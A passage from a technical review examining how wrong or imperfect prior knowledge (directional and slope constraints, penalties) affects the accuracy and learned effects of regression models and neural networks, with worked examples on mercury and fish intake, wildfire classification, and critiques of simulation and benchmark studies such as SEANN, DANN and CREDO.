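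The mean squared error rises from 0 to 1.44. This is exactly the ablation gap, as a formula in *Feature Importance* (2023) confirms. In a linear model, the gap is the squared slope times the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict:

$$(-2)^2\times0.36=1.44$$

The loss of accuracy is therefore bounded, and the model still predicts better than always guessing the mean, which has an error of 1.80. But the learned effect of mercury is now protective, even though the researcher did not constrain it. A check of the fish effect would find no violation of the prior.

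*S-values* (Leamer, 2015) restates a theorem from Leamer's earlier work that explains when this can happen. Dropping one input from a linear regression can reverse the sign of another's coefficient only if the dropped input's t-value (its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error) is at least as large in absolute terms as the other's. Here, the t-value of fish is twice that of mercury in absolute terms, so the opposite mistake does less harm. Forcing mercury to be protective sets its slope to 0 and leaves fish with a slope of −1.2, which still has the right sign, at a cost of 0.36.

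The Faroese data contain a real case of such a reversal. Before Budtz-Jørgensen and colleagues adjusted for fish intake, mercury seemed to improve children's spatial ability slightly. After they adjusted for fish intake and the error in measuring it, the estimated effect was harmful but not statistically significant.

Adding a correct prior about mercury raises the error to 1.80. If neither mercury nor fish may lower the predicted risk, both slopes become 0. The correct prior removes mercury's apparent benefit, which was false but made the predictions more accurate.

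A penalty does less damage than the hard constraint, but it can also reverse the mercury effect. With a squared penalty of weight 1 on one-unit steps in the wrong direction, the fish slope is about −0.53, the mercury slope is −0.18 and the error is 0.78.

### No ceiling for wrong slopes

A model that ignores an input has a slope of 0 for that input, so it violates any prior that specifies a nonzero slope. The second step of Kriuk's proof fails for such priors. It also fails for the minimum slopes that Altendorf and colleagues imposed, because a slope of 0 doesn't reach the minimum.

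For a single input with true slope $\beta$ and imposed slope $v$, a hard constraint makes each prediction wrong by $(v-\beta)x$. A penalty of weight $\lambda$ moves the learned slope only part of the way, to $(\beta+\lambda v)/(1+\lambda)$. The added mean squared errors are

$$\text{hard: }(v-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(x),\qquad \text{penalty, if Var}(x)=1:\ \left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2(v-\beta)^2$$

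Dropping the input adds $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(x)$. The table uses a true slope of 1 and an input variance of 1, so the ablation gap is 1.

| Imposed slope | Cost of a hard constraint | Cost of a penalty with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 |
| −2 | 9 | 2.25 |

With an imposed slope of −2, the hard constraint produces nine times as much error as dropping the input, and even the penalty produces more than twice as much. A prior that specified only the direction of the effect, and got it wrong, would produce an error of at most 1.

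Under a hard constraint, a slope with the right sign is also worse than no input at all if it is more than twice the true slope. Imposed slopes between 0 and the true slope always increase the error by less than the ablation gap. A researcher who doubts a published effect size therefore takes less risk by imposing a weaker effect than a stronger one.

The other inputs can compensate for part of the error, but their own effects change as a result. If the fish slope is fixed at −4, twice its true value, the error is 1.44, the same as when fish is left out of the model, and the mercury slope rises from 1 to 2.6. If the fish slope is fixed at +2, the error is 5.76 and the mercury slope falls to −2.2.

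### Why more data may not help

When the loss is averaged over the data and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is fixed, more data do not weaken a wrong prior. *Bias Correction for Regularized Regression* (2016) derives the error that remains with unlimited data for ridge regression, which pulls slopes toward 0. For one input with variance 1 and true slope $\beta$, this error is $-\lambda\beta/(1+\lambda)$. If the penalty pulls the slope toward $v$ instead of 0, the error becomes $-\lambda(\beta-v)/(1+\lambda)$, which is −1.5 for the penalty in the last row of the table.

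SEANN's logarithmic confidence weights help only a little against a wrong prior. In the earlier case of 600 rows of data and a meta-analysis of 50,000 people, a true slope of 1 and a published slope of −2 give a learned slope of about −0.7. With 600,000 rows, the learned slope would still be about −0.3.

Summing the prediction errors lets the prior's influence fade as the number of examples grows. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) shows that penalizing regression estimates for their distance from a non-zero target is equivalent to using a normally distributed prior centered on that target. If the prior counts for as much as 100 observations, the true slope is 1 and the target is −2, the learned slope is on average −0.5 with 100 examples, 0.73 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 10,000.

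In small samples, a wrong slope can even improve the estimate, because the pull toward a fixed number reduces the effect of chance. Let $s$ be the standard error of the slope without a prior, and $d$ the distance between the prior and the truth. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the mean squared error of the slope is

$$\frac{s^2+\lambda^2d^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

At $\lambda=1$, this is lower than $s^2$ as long as the prior is wrong by less than about 1.7 standard errors. The best weight is $s^2/d^2$, which always gives some improvement, however wrong the prior is. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for nonlinear models. The target need not be correct if the weight is well chosen, but closer targets help more. Claes and colleagues also report a case in which an imperfect curve improved a network.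 But the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with a hundred times as much data, a prior used at a fixed weight can be only a tenth as wrong before it makes the estimate worse.

Doumèche (2026), in *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression*, proves related results for priors that take the form of a differential equation, such as the wave equation. One bound on the prediction error includes the penalty weight times $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is a limit on how far the true function departs from the equation. If $\delta$ exceeds a certain threshold, the prior can improve the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. The threshold falls as data accumulate, provided the true function is smoother than the equation requires. For the wave equation in two dimensions and functions with three derivatives, the threshold is proportional to $n^{-1/8}$,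 where $n$ is the number of data points, so 256 times as much data halves it.

Doumèche also simulated the wave equation, choosing the penalty weights that gave the lowest test error. When the equation was exactly right, the error with the prior fell from 83% of the error without it to less than half as the data grew. When the departure from the equation was a tenth of the threshold for 10,000 examples, the error with the prior stayed around 80% of the error without it. When the departure equalled that threshold, the prior made almost no difference.

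In practice, nobody knows how wrong the prior is, but Doumèche proves that choosing the weight by validation error gives the same bounds without this knowledge, apart from a constant factor and a small extra term. This protects predictions on similar data but not the learned effect, as the missing fish column showed.

### Wildfires and inputs that stand in for others

Kriuk's wildfire study shows how much the apparent harm from a prior depends on the other inputs. Kriuk used boosted trees to sort the 26,681 records into controlled burns, uncontrolled burns and wildfires, with hard constraints on the effects of temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation. He measured accuracy by macro-F1, which scores each class from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. He trained the models with and without each fire's latitude and longitude, which he left unconstrained.

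| Model | Macro-F1 with coordinates | Macro-F1 without coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.8316 | 0.7358 |
| Weather directions imposed | 0.7843 | 0.3888 |
| Weather inputs removed | 0.7028 | 0.3132 |
| Cost of the prior | 0.0473 | 0.3470 |
| Ablation gap | 0.1288 | 0.4226 |

When Kriuk estimated the directions from the training data, the same prior worsened performance by 0.047 with coordinates and by 0.347 without them. The textbook directions, under which heat and wind make fires more severe and humidity and rain make them less severe, gave almost the same results, 0.050 and 0.352.

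Without coordinates, scores dropped mainly for the two rare classes. The score for controlled burns, about 1% of the records, dropped from 0.60 to 0, and the score for uncontrolled burns dropped from 0.65 to 0.23. The score for wildfires, 89% of the records, hardly changed.

The coordinates made the prior seem to do little harm because location carries a good deal of information about the local climate and the kinds of fire that occur there. In what Kriuk calls shielding, a model with coordinates relies less on the weather inputs, so its performance drops less when a constraint restricts their use.

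The mercury example shows that shielding can hide a wrong prior. Suppose the data also include a second, unconstrained record of fish intake, with a random error of standard deviation 0.2. Forcing the model to treat the original fish variable as harmful now adds only 0.144 to the prediction error instead of 1.44, and the mercury slope is 0.84 instead of −0.6. The prior is as wrong as before, but the model gets nearly all its information about fish from the second record. If that record were a perfect copy of the first, the wrong prior would add no error.

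Kriuk therefore recommends reporting the ablation gap and the unconstrained inputs along with the cost. He treats a cost close to the gap as evidence against the prior, and a cost far below the gap as weak evidence for the prior. By this standard, the weather prior did badly without coordinates, where it removed 82% of the value of the weather inputs.

A missing confounder can also produce a high ratio. If the mercury data lack the fish column, the correct prior that mercury is harmful worsens the fit by 0.36, which is the whole ablation gap. The wildfire records had no usable dates, so Kriuk could not adjust for the season. The directions fit these data badly, but that doesn't show whether they are wrong about cause and effect.

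### Where the ceiling does not apply

The theorem compares the best possible models, but a researcher has one model fitted to a finite sample. For a single input and normally distributed outcome noise, *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression* (Bellec, 2015) shows that a finite sample adds little error. Even if the assumed direction is wrong, the expected error of isotonic regression at the training points is at most that of the best constant prediction plus $\sigma^2\log(en)/n$. With 600 examples, the extra term is about 1.2% of the noise variance.

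A constant can be a poor standard of comparison, though. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) proves that if the true curve is far from monotone, isotonic regression can have a larger error than the raw outcomes.

With several inputs and a complicated training procedure, chance and imperfect optimisation can reverse the expected ranking of the models. In the wildfire study, Kriuk made 318 comparisons in which one model should in theory do at least as well as another. In 18 of them it did worse, by up to 0.022, and in two of those 18 a constrained model did worse than the model without weather inputs. He treats 0.022 as the smallest difference the experiment can detect, but the true limit may be higher because every run used the same random seed.

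This matters most under stricter testing. When Kriuk tested on 2-degree geographical blocks held out of training, the ablation gap fell to 0.043 and the harm from the wrong prior to 0.018, which is too small to interpret. With 10-degree blocks, the gap was 0.005, so the experiment could not have measured the harm from any directional prior on the weather inputs, right or wrong.

Measurement error also lowers the ceiling on the harm from a wrong direction, because a badly measured input helps the model less. When fish intake is measured with an error of standard deviation 0.75, the ablation gap for fish on the noisy test is 0.56 instead of 1.44, and forcing fish to be harmful raises the error by the same 0.56. On the clean test, the same prior raises the error by 0.90, so a noisy test can make a wrong direction look less harmful than it is. A noisy test can also make a slope prior look more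 harmful than it is. A model with the correct fish slope of −2 has an error of 2.25 on the noisy test, compared with 1.44 for a model without fish, so even a correct slope prior can raise the error by more than the ablation gap.

The ceiling also depends on the population in which researchers measure the gap. Suppose a model trained with the wrong fish prior is later used where people eat only low-mercury fish, so that fish intake and mercury are uncorrelated. The model's slopes are still −0.6 for mercury and 0 for fish, but its error is now 6.56, which is worse than the error of 5 from predicting the mean. The original ablation gap of 1.44 did not show that this could happen.

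Kriuk makes a similar point about fires outside the region of the training data. Coordinates gave 93% of the full model's score in the test with 2-degree blocks, but they can't show how fires behave on another continent. A model has to rely on the weather there. Constraining a weather effect to the correct direction could therefore help much more than the drop in score it causes in the original region suggests, though constraining it to the wrong direction could also do much more damage.

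## Simulations with increasing noise and missing values

In a simulation, researchers write the formula that generates the data, so they can compare a network's learned effects with the true ones as well as score its predictions. They can also add errors in steps and see how quickly each model gets worse. Guimbaud and colleagues did this for SEANN, and Muralidhar and colleagues for DANN. Kitouni and colleagues tested their monotone network on a noisy curve with gaps in the data. Atwya and Panoutsos (2022), in *Structure optimization of prior-knowledge-guided neural networks*, compared networks with and without priors on 14 known functions, with many repetitions but no added noise. Every study used a network without the prior as its baseline.

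| Experiment | What the researchers degraded | Test data | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEANN, noise sweep | All inputs, with random error | Apparently clean | Not stated |
| SEANN, missing values | 25% or 50% of values, replaced by the mean | Complete | Not stated |
| SEANN, one noisy input | Fish intake, with random error | Clean | Not stated |
| SEANN, missing confounder | Fish intake, removed entirely | Also without fish intake | Not stated |
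| DANN | 10% to 50% of examples, mostly by swapping outcomes | Clean | Not stated |
| Noisy logarithm | Outcomes, with random error, and one stretch of the input | True curve, compared by eye | 4 sets of noise in all, 10 random starts each |
| 14 functions | Nothing | Clean | 24 random starts |

*The Spectral Neuron* (2026), which fits monotone and other curves to noisy outcomes, explains why such studies use clean test data. Its validation data are as noisy as its training data because validation is part of training, but its test points lie on the exact curve because the test checks whether the model learned the true function. Using clean test data hardly matters when the noise is purely random and only in the outcomes, since a noisy test adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error. It matters a great deal when the inputs contain errors, because a clean test then favours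 models with a correct prior.

In nearly all of these experiments, the prior agrees exactly with the formula that generated the data. Salim and colleagues tested DIM more realistically by adding random bumps to rising curves, so the prior was right about the overall trend but wrong in places. However, all 5,000 of their cases had the same level of outcome noise, so the test doesn't show how the prior's value changes as data get worse.

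### Random error in SEANN's inputs

The full formula for the risk score in the mercury and fish example is

$$\text{risk}=1+\text{mercury}-2\cdot\text{fish}+5\cdot\text{stress}+10\cos(\text{BMI})$$

The outcomes contained no noise. Guimbaud and colleagues split the 1,000 artificial people into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Both networks had one hidden layer, and training stopped once the validation error had not improved for 10 passes through the data.

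In the noise sweep, random error was added to all four inputs, and SEANN was given the exact coefficients of mercury, fish and stress. BMI had no prior because its effect is curved. As the noise increased, SEANN had a higher $R^2$ (the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for) and more accurate effects than the unconstrained network, but showed no significant gain for BMI.

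The formula implies that most of the gain in accuracy must have come from stress, which is unrelated to the other inputs. Stress accounts for 25 of the outcome's total variance of about 46.8, BMI for about 20, and mercury and fish together for only 1.8. Suppose the error in each input has a standard deviation of 1. With unlimited data, an unconstrained model then learns a stress slope of 2.5 instead of 5, which lowers $R^2$ on a clean test by 0.13. Its wrong slopes for mercury and fish lower it by only 0.016. Stress therefore accounts for about nine tenths of what the priors can add to accuracy, and $R^2$ barely reflects whether the network has separated mercury from fish.

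If the test inputs were as noisy as the training inputs, the same correct slopes would lower $R^2$ by about 0.35 compared with the unconstrained model. The sweep therefore supports using SEANN when the training measurements are poor but later ones are good, but not when the measurements stay poor.

In a second experiment, Guimbaud and colleagues added error only to fish intake, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and gave SEANN only the fish coefficient. They scored each effect by the average absolute difference between the network's Shapley values and those of the true formula. For a straight-line effect of a standardised input, this score is about 0.8 times the error in the slope, so we can convert the slopes predicted by measurement error theory into expected scores.

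| Input | Expected without a prior, unlimited data | Unconstrained network | SEANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| Mercury | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.53 |
| Stress | 0 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| BMI | 0 | 1.74 | 1.64 |

As the theory predicts, a correct prior about fish, the badly measured input, also improved the estimated effect of mercury, which is correlated with it. But the improvement was only about half of what was possible, since fixing the fish slope at −2 should return the mercury slope to exactly 1.

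Some of the remaining error for mercury probably comes from imprecision in the networks themselves, because they also misestimated the effect of stress, which had no measurement error. Both networks got that effect wrong by about 1, which for a straight line would mean a slope of about 3.8 or 6.2 instead of 5.

An analyst could use the same prior in a simpler regression by adding twice the recorded fish intake to each risk score, then fitting straight lines for mercury and stress and a flexible curve for BMI. With 600 people and a well-fitted BMI curve, the mercury slope would have a standard error of about 0.06, giving an expected score of about 0.04 instead of SEANN's 0.53. Guimbaud and colleagues compared SEANN only with the unconstrained network, so their experiment shows that the prior helps but not that a neural network is a good way to use it.

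They repeated the experiment with the odds-ratio version and an error of 1.5. The score for mercury improved from 0.087 to 0.050. These scores are much smaller because the predictions are probabilities. They reported the effects for both versions of this experiment, but not the accuracy of the predictions.

### Missing values filled with the mean

For the missing-value sweep, Guimbaud and colleagues used a yes-or-no outcome and three inputs:

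$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{mercury}-2\cdot\text{fish}+5\cdot\text{stress})}}$$

They removed values completely at random from the training and validation sets and filled the gaps with the mean. SEANN received the correct odds ratios for all three inputs. The effect error in the table is the sum of the Shapley scores over the inputs.

| Values missing | c-statistic, unconstrained | c-statistic, SEANN | Effect error, unconstrained | Effect error, SEANN |
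|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.083 | 0.137 |
| 25% | 0.930 | 0.975 | 0.262 | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.915 | 0.950 | 0.318 | 0.204 |

With missing values, SEANN was better on both measures. It avoided about two thirds of the drop in the c-statistic when 25% of values were missing, and a little over 40% of the drop when 50% were missing. Its effect errors were about a third lower.

With complete data, SEANN's effects were less accurate than those of the unconstrained network. The priors cannot explain this, because the true formula satisfies them exactly and so has a penalty of zero. The difference must come from chance or from the penalty's effect on training, perhaps through the numerical instability of the odds-ratio penalty. Guimbaud and colleagues report a single value for each setting. With 200 test cases, a c-statistic near 0.93 varies by about 0.02 by chance, although the difference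 between two models tested on the same people varies less.

The outcomes themselves seem to contain almost no chance. If Guimbaud and colleagues had drawn each person's outcome at random with probability $p$, even the true formula would have a c-statistic of only about 0.97. A score of 0.999 suggests that the outcome was simply "yes" whenever $p$ exceeded 0.5. On that assumption, one can work out how some simpler methods would do on the same complete test data:

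| Method | Expected c-statistic |
|---|---|
| Adding up the published effects, with no training data | 1 |
| Linear regression on mean-imputed data, 50% missing | About 0.99 |
| Linear regression on the complete records only, 50% missing | About 0.99 |
| Ranking people by stress alone | About 0.98 |

All of these are better than SEANN's 0.975 and 0.950. The published effects alone rank everybody perfectly because SEANN received the correct odds ratio for every input in the formula. Training could only add the intercept, which doesn't affect the ranking. Guimbaud and colleagues cite a real risk score for psychosis that was built only from the literature. A fair test of combining knowledge with data would include such a score and leave the network something to learn that isn't in the literature.

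Linear regression does well here because stress dominates the outcome and is unrelated to the other inputs. Mean imputation still distorts the slopes of mercury and fish, but this barely changes the ranking. The unconstrained network's score of 0.915 therefore can't be due only to lost information. One likely cause is that mean imputation gives half of the people the same value for an input. A flexible network can bend its curve around that value to fit them, which makes its predictions worse for people in the test set who really are near the average. Linear regression can't fit such a bend, and SEANN's penalty discourages it.

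If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that a correct slope prior can protect a flexible network from a crude method of imputation, but not that the prior is still needed with a better method. Guimbaud and colleagues did not try estimating each missing value from the other inputs, adding a marker for missing values, or dropping incomplete records. They also tested only values missing completely at random, the mildest case.

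### A missing confounder and a duplicated input

In their last experiment, Guimbaud and colleagues removed fish intake completely. The unconstrained network learned a protective effect for mercury, and its Shapley score of 1.32 was close to the 1.28 expected from a learned slope of −0.6 instead of 1.

A penalty alone would force a compromise between the correct mercury effect and the best predictions. SEANN therefore received two identical columns of mercury values, with the prior applied to only one of them. The constrained column could then show the known effect, while the copy could capture the information in mercury levels about fish intake. The constrained column scored 0.013, so its effect was almost exactly right. The copy scored 0.43 against the true effect of fish. In the odds-ratio version, the score for mercury improved from 0.128 to 0.048.

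This works so well because the data determine only the sum of the two slopes, which is −0.6. If the prior fixes the first slope at 1, the second becomes −1.6, and the predictions are exactly those of an unconstrained linear model. The prior therefore neither lowers nor raises accuracy here, whereas a penalty on a single mercury column lowers it. The copy's slope of −1.6 is the part of the fish effect that mercury can predict, $-2\times0.8$, so it understates the true effect of −2 even with unlimited data.

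For the same reason, the data cannot show whether the prior is correct. If the published slope were 3 instead of 1, the model would learn a slope of −3.6 for the copy and fit the data just as well. The correct effect in the first column comes entirely from the literature.

The duplicated column also makes the learned effect harder to use. The learned effect of one mercury column holds the other fixed, but any change in a person's mercury level changes both columns. If a doctor enters a higher mercury level in both, the predicted risk falls by 0.6 per unit. That is the right prediction for a new patient with more mercury, who probably also eats more fish. To tell a patient what would happen if only their mercury level changed, the doctor has to read the effect from the constrained column alone.

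### Swapped outcomes in DANN's experiments

Muralidhar and colleagues put the errors in the outcomes. Their first task uses a variant of the Bohachevsky function, a standard test function shaped like a bowl with small waves:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+2x_2^2+0.3\cos(3\pi x_1)+0.4\cos(4\pi x_2)+0.7$$

Each example has three versions, with $x_1$ at its original value, multiplied by 6 and multiplied by 12, so the outcome rises from each version to the next. The second task, on oxygen in seawater, uses inputs measured by a float in the North Atlantic. The oxygen levels came from a formula, so this task is also a simulation, although the paper calls it a real-world dataset.

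To add noise, the researchers chose a percentage of the examples at random and swapped the outcomes of the first and second versions. In the same percentage of other examples, they swapped the outcomes of the second and third versions. They then trained DANN, which penalises predictions in the wrong order, and the same network without that penalty. Both networks also had a penalty on large weights, and the test data contained no swaps. Each reduction in root mean squared error given below is an average over noise levels from 10% to 50%.

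| Task and prior | Noisy validation data | Clean validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Bohachevsky, direction | 32.7% | 42.7% |
| Oxygen, direction | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| Bohachevsky, normal range | 14.7% | Not reported |

The average of these five figures is 22.1%. Another five experiments varied the amount of training data at a fixed noise level, and the average reduction was 16.9%, with a low of 4%. The paper's headline figures combine all ten experiments, giving an average improvement of 19.5% and a range from 4% to 42.7%. Results for single settings vary more. In the oxygen task with noisy validation data, the improvement was 2% at the lowest noise level and 9% at the highest. In the Bohachevsky task with clean validation data, DANN did not beat the plain network at the smallest training size, where a prior should be most useful.

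Every swap breaks the rule that the penalty enforces, so this noise suits the method well. Ordinary random noise would put only some pairs in the wrong order, mostly those with similar outcomes. The penalty weight was chosen on test data, which also favours DANN somewhat.

But the swaps don't reverse the direction on average. Suppose the three versions have true outcomes of 1, 2 and 4, and the noise level is 30%. The average recorded outcomes are

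$$0.7\cdot1+0.3\cdot2=1.3,\qquad 0.4\cdot2+0.3\cdot1+0.3\cdot4=2.3,\qquad 0.7\cdot4+0.3\cdot2=3.4$$

The order stays the same, but the difference between the lowest and highest average outcomes shrinks from 3 to 2.1. The same calculation shows that the order holds at every noise level up to 50%. A network with enough data to learn these averages would already satisfy the directional prior, so the penalty could not correct the shrinkage. DANN's advantage must come mainly from reducing the tendency of a large network with few examples to memorise individual swaps. The noise experiments on direction in the Bohachevsky task used only 40% of the available training data and networks with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units.

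In the experiments with a normal range, Muralidhar and colleagues introduced a different kind of error by exchanging $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the affected examples. The typical values of these variables are 5 and 20, and exchanging them lowers a typical outcome from about 826 to about 451. The range prior excludes such low predictions. However, they calculated the range from clean outcomes, so DANN had information from uncorrupted data that the plain network lacked. An obvious method to compare with DANN would have been to use the same range to discard impossible outcomes before training.

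Muralidhar and colleagues also tested several directional priors at once in the oxygen task, with 20% noise. Error was highest without priors and lowest with priors for pressure, temperature and salinity together. In all of these tests they measured accuracy, but not whether the learned effects had the right size. The example above suggests that a directional penalty would leave the effects too small.

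### A noisy curve with gaps

Kitouni and colleagues simulated data with one input, $x$, and an outcome equal to $\log(x)$ plus random noise whose variance grows with $x$. Because of the noise, the recorded outcomes sometimes fall as $x$ rises, although the true curve never does. They left out the data at one end of the range in some tests and in the middle in the others. Each of the four tests had its own random draw of noise, and they trained every network from 10 random starting points.

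The unconstrained networks fitted the noise. Beyond the last data points, their predictions depended largely on the final one or two outcomes, and in the middle gap their behaviour was even less predictable. The monotone networks' predictions were much smoother and always rose, even when the last few points suggested a fall. The results are graphs without error scores, so they show the kind of mistake the constraint prevents but not how much accuracy it adds.

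A monotone constraint gives more protection in a gap between data points than beyond the last one. Suppose there are no data between $x=2$ and $x=4$, and the network is right at both ends, where the logarithm is 0.69 and 1.39. Any monotone curve must then stay between those two values inside the gap, so its error there can't exceed 0.7. Beyond the last point, monotonicity puts no upper limit on a rising curve. The network's limit on steepness does, but only loosely, because the slope in this experiment could be anything from 0 to 2, while the true slope at $x=5$ is 0.2.

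That limit on steepness also complicates the comparison, because it gave the monotone networks a second advantage over the unconstrained ones. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the limit alone provides much of the protection against noise. Kitouni and colleagues fitted networks without a monotone constraint to a sine curve with one very noisy point. The unconstrained networks bent toward the outlier, while the networks with limited steepness were almost unaffected by it.

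Part of the improvement on the logarithm may therefore come from making the network smoother rather than from requiring its curve to rise. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary methods against overfitting could also have made the unconstrained networks smoother. But those methods would not guarantee a rising curve, which the particle physicists needed.

### Repeated training and a penalty that was too small

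Most of these studies do not report how much results vary when the same network starts training from different random weights. Atwya and Panoutsos measured this by training each network 24 times on each of 14 functions of two inputs, usually with 1,000 examples. Their main prior was the function's exact values at 4,000 points on the boundary of its range. They also tried the value at the centre and the symmetry of the function. None of these priors specifies the direction or slope of an effect, and the boundary values amount to extra, error-free training data.

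When both networks had 100 hidden units, the prior made no statistically significant difference to the average error or its variability on any of the 14 functions. On the version of the Bohachevsky function tested, the average error was 21.1 without the prior and 21.7 with it. In his thesis, *Prior-guided Machine Learning for Monitoring Advanced Manufacturing Processes*, Atwya (2022) concludes that a network with a prior is unlikely to do significantly better than a plain network of the same structure.

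The experiment does not support such a general conclusion, because the prior's penalty had a weight of only $10^{-6}$, which was too small to have an effect. When Atwya and Panoutsos used the same penalty on large network weights as in the plain network, the average Bohachevsky error was 21.11 without a prior and with prior weights of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. A weight of $10^{-4}$ changed it only to 21.12. The published paper is more cautious than the thesis and says that a network with a prior may not do better if nobody tunes the weights.

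Atwya and Panoutsos did get lower errors when they used cross-validation to choose the number of hidden units. The best version also counted violations of the prior when comparing sizes, and it beat the plain network on 6 of the 14 functions. But they fixed the plain network at 100 units instead of tuning its size in the same way. A later chapter of Atwya's thesis adjusts the penalty weights during training and reports errors up to 21.5% lower with the boundary prior on one test problem. This kind of prior can evidently help once the penalty has a noticeable weight.

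The spread between runs is the most useful figure for judging the other simulations. For the plain network on the Bohachevsky function, the standard deviation over 24 starts was 3.67, or 17% of the average error. If DANN's networks varied as much, two identical networks trained once each would typically differ by about 25%, and an average over five noise levels would still vary by about 11%. This is only a rough guide because the tasks differ. By that standard, DANN's improvements of 33% and 43% in the Bohachevsky task are too large to be chance, but its 7% improvement in the oxygen task could easily be chance.

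## Tests on benchmark and real datasets

Researchers don't know the true effects in real data, so they mostly test whether a plausible prior improves accuracy. Several teams have tested CREDO, partial dependence steering, DIM and networks with a built-in direction this way, usually on some artificial datasets as well. Only some of their tests involve imperfect data.

| Test | What the researchers varied | Imperfection |
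|---|---|---|
| CREDO, noisy inputs | Random error in the test inputs | Error in inputs at use |
| CREDO, new range | Test inputs beyond the training range | Use outside the training range |
| Partial dependence steering | Number of training examples and the range they covered | Few samples, and use outside the training range |
| DIM | Penalty weight and type of network | None |
| Benchmark of monotone networks | Network design | None |

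None of these teams added error to the training inputs or removed values, so their tests do not cover the conditions in SEANN's simulations.

### Noise added only to the test inputs

Kancheti and colleagues trained networks on clean data from two datasets, then added normally distributed errors to the test inputs. For AutoMPG, a dataset about cars, the network predicts whether mileage is better than average. The prior is that mileage falls as weight, horsepower and displacement (engine volume) rise. For SANGIOVESE, an artificial dataset about vineyards, the network predicts whether the grape yield is above average. The priors are that acidity lowers the yield and that potassium and polyphenols have no direct effect on it.

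| Variance of the added error | AutoMPG, unconstrained | AutoMPG, CREDO | SANGIOVESE, unconstrained | SANGIOVESE, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.05% | 87.34% | 82.95% | 82.60% |
| 0.2 | 86.07% | 84.80% | 73.15% | 73.95% |
| 0.5 | 79.74% | 83.54% | 61.60% | 63.20% |
| 1.0 | 68.35% | 79.74% | 55.45% | 56.00% |

The 11-point gap in the last row comes from very few cars. AutoMPG has 398 cars, and Kancheti and colleagues kept a fifth of them for testing. All six accuracies with added noise match, within rounding, whole numbers of correct answers out of 79. The constrained network therefore got one fewer car right at the lowest noise level, three more at the middle level and nine more at the highest.

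The probability of a nine-car difference arising by chance depends on how often the two networks disagreed. If they disagreed on 15 cars and the constrained network was right about 12 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If they disagreed on 19 cars and the split was 14 to 5, the figure would be 6%. Kancheti and colleagues give a single result for each setting, which doesn't show how much the results would vary with another draw of noise or another training run.

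SANGIOVESE has 2,000 test cases, so the gains of 0.6 to 1.6 points amount to between 11 and 32 cases. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, although the error in the difference is probably smaller because both networks were tested on the same cases. At the highest noise level, neither network was much more accurate than a coin toss.

As noise increased, accuracy fell much faster on SANGIOVESE than on AutoMPG. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) describes a similar pattern for ordinary networks on five other datasets, which could be clearly ranked by their robustness to noise. Results from two datasets and three noise levels are therefore weak evidence for a general claim about priors.

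### Flatter effects as an explanation

With noisy test inputs, as with noisy training inputs, the best slope for prediction is flatter than the true one. If an input and its noise both have variance 1, the best slope is half the true slope and gives half the prediction error. A prior could therefore make a network more robust just by flattening its learned effects, even if that moved them away from the truth.

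For yes-or-no predictions, halving every effect would change nothing, because each prediction would stay on the same side of the cut-off. The balance between the inputs' effects matters more. The unconstrained AutoMPG network had learned that mileage rises with displacement. Because heavy cars tend to have large engines, a network can offset such a mistake by exaggerating the effect of weight. Suppose, as an extreme case, that standardised weight and displacement are always equal. Slopes of −3 for weight and 1 for displacement then give the same predictions as slopes of −1 for both. But if each input acquires an independent error of variance $s$, the error variance of the prediction is $10s$ with the first pair of slopes and $2s$ with the second.

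A prior that mileage falls with displacement rules out the unbalanced slopes. A general penalty on large effects would also do so, without any knowledge of cars, because −1 and −1 have the smallest sum of squares among all pairs that add up to −2. In SANGIOVESE, two of the three priors were themselves slopes of zero. The unconstrained network's predictions changed with potassium and polyphenols. The constrained network's predictions barely did, so errors in those two inputs could have little effect on them.

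Flatter effects could thus explain the whole result. In this test, Kancheti and colleagues compared CREDO only with the unconstrained network. Both networks used a penalty on large weights, as well as dropout, which limits overfitting by switching off random neurons during training. This makes the comparison fairer but does not rule out that explanation. A better control would be a network with CREDO's kind of penalty and every prior slope set to zero, or one trained on inputs with added noise.

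On clean data, the priors usually reduced accuracy a little. The loss on AutoMPG was 0.7 points, equivalent to less than one car in the test set. On COMPAS, which contains criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending, accuracy fell from 67.90% to 67.09% when the network had to ignore race. On Boston house prices it fell from 88.2% to 85.3%, or about three of the 102 homes in the test set. A few datasets showed small gains, such as half a point on income prediction.

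The learned effects changed much more than the accuracy did. For displacement, the correlation between the learned curve and the prior rose from −0.945 to 0.977. But this shows only that the penalty moved the curve toward the prior. Kancheti and colleagues assumed the prior's direction and chose the slope that gave the best validation accuracy, so the prior itself came partly from the same data.

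### Small samples and unfamiliar ranges

Kancheti and colleagues also tested CREDO outside the training range, where the prior helped only modestly. After training on $\log(1+2x)$ for $x$ from 0 to 1, they tested on $x$ from 1 to 2. The mean squared error was 0.094 without the prior and 0.073 with it, while a curve that stayed flat after $x=1$ would have had an error of 0.098. On $\sin(x)+e^y$, they trained with $y$ from 0 to 1 and tested with $y$ from 1 to 2. The error was 21.75 without the prior and 20.29 with it. Both networks did far worse than staying flat after $y=1$, which would have given an error of about 5.6, even though the prior was right. CREDO checks slopes only at the training points, so the prior did not constrain the network beyond them.

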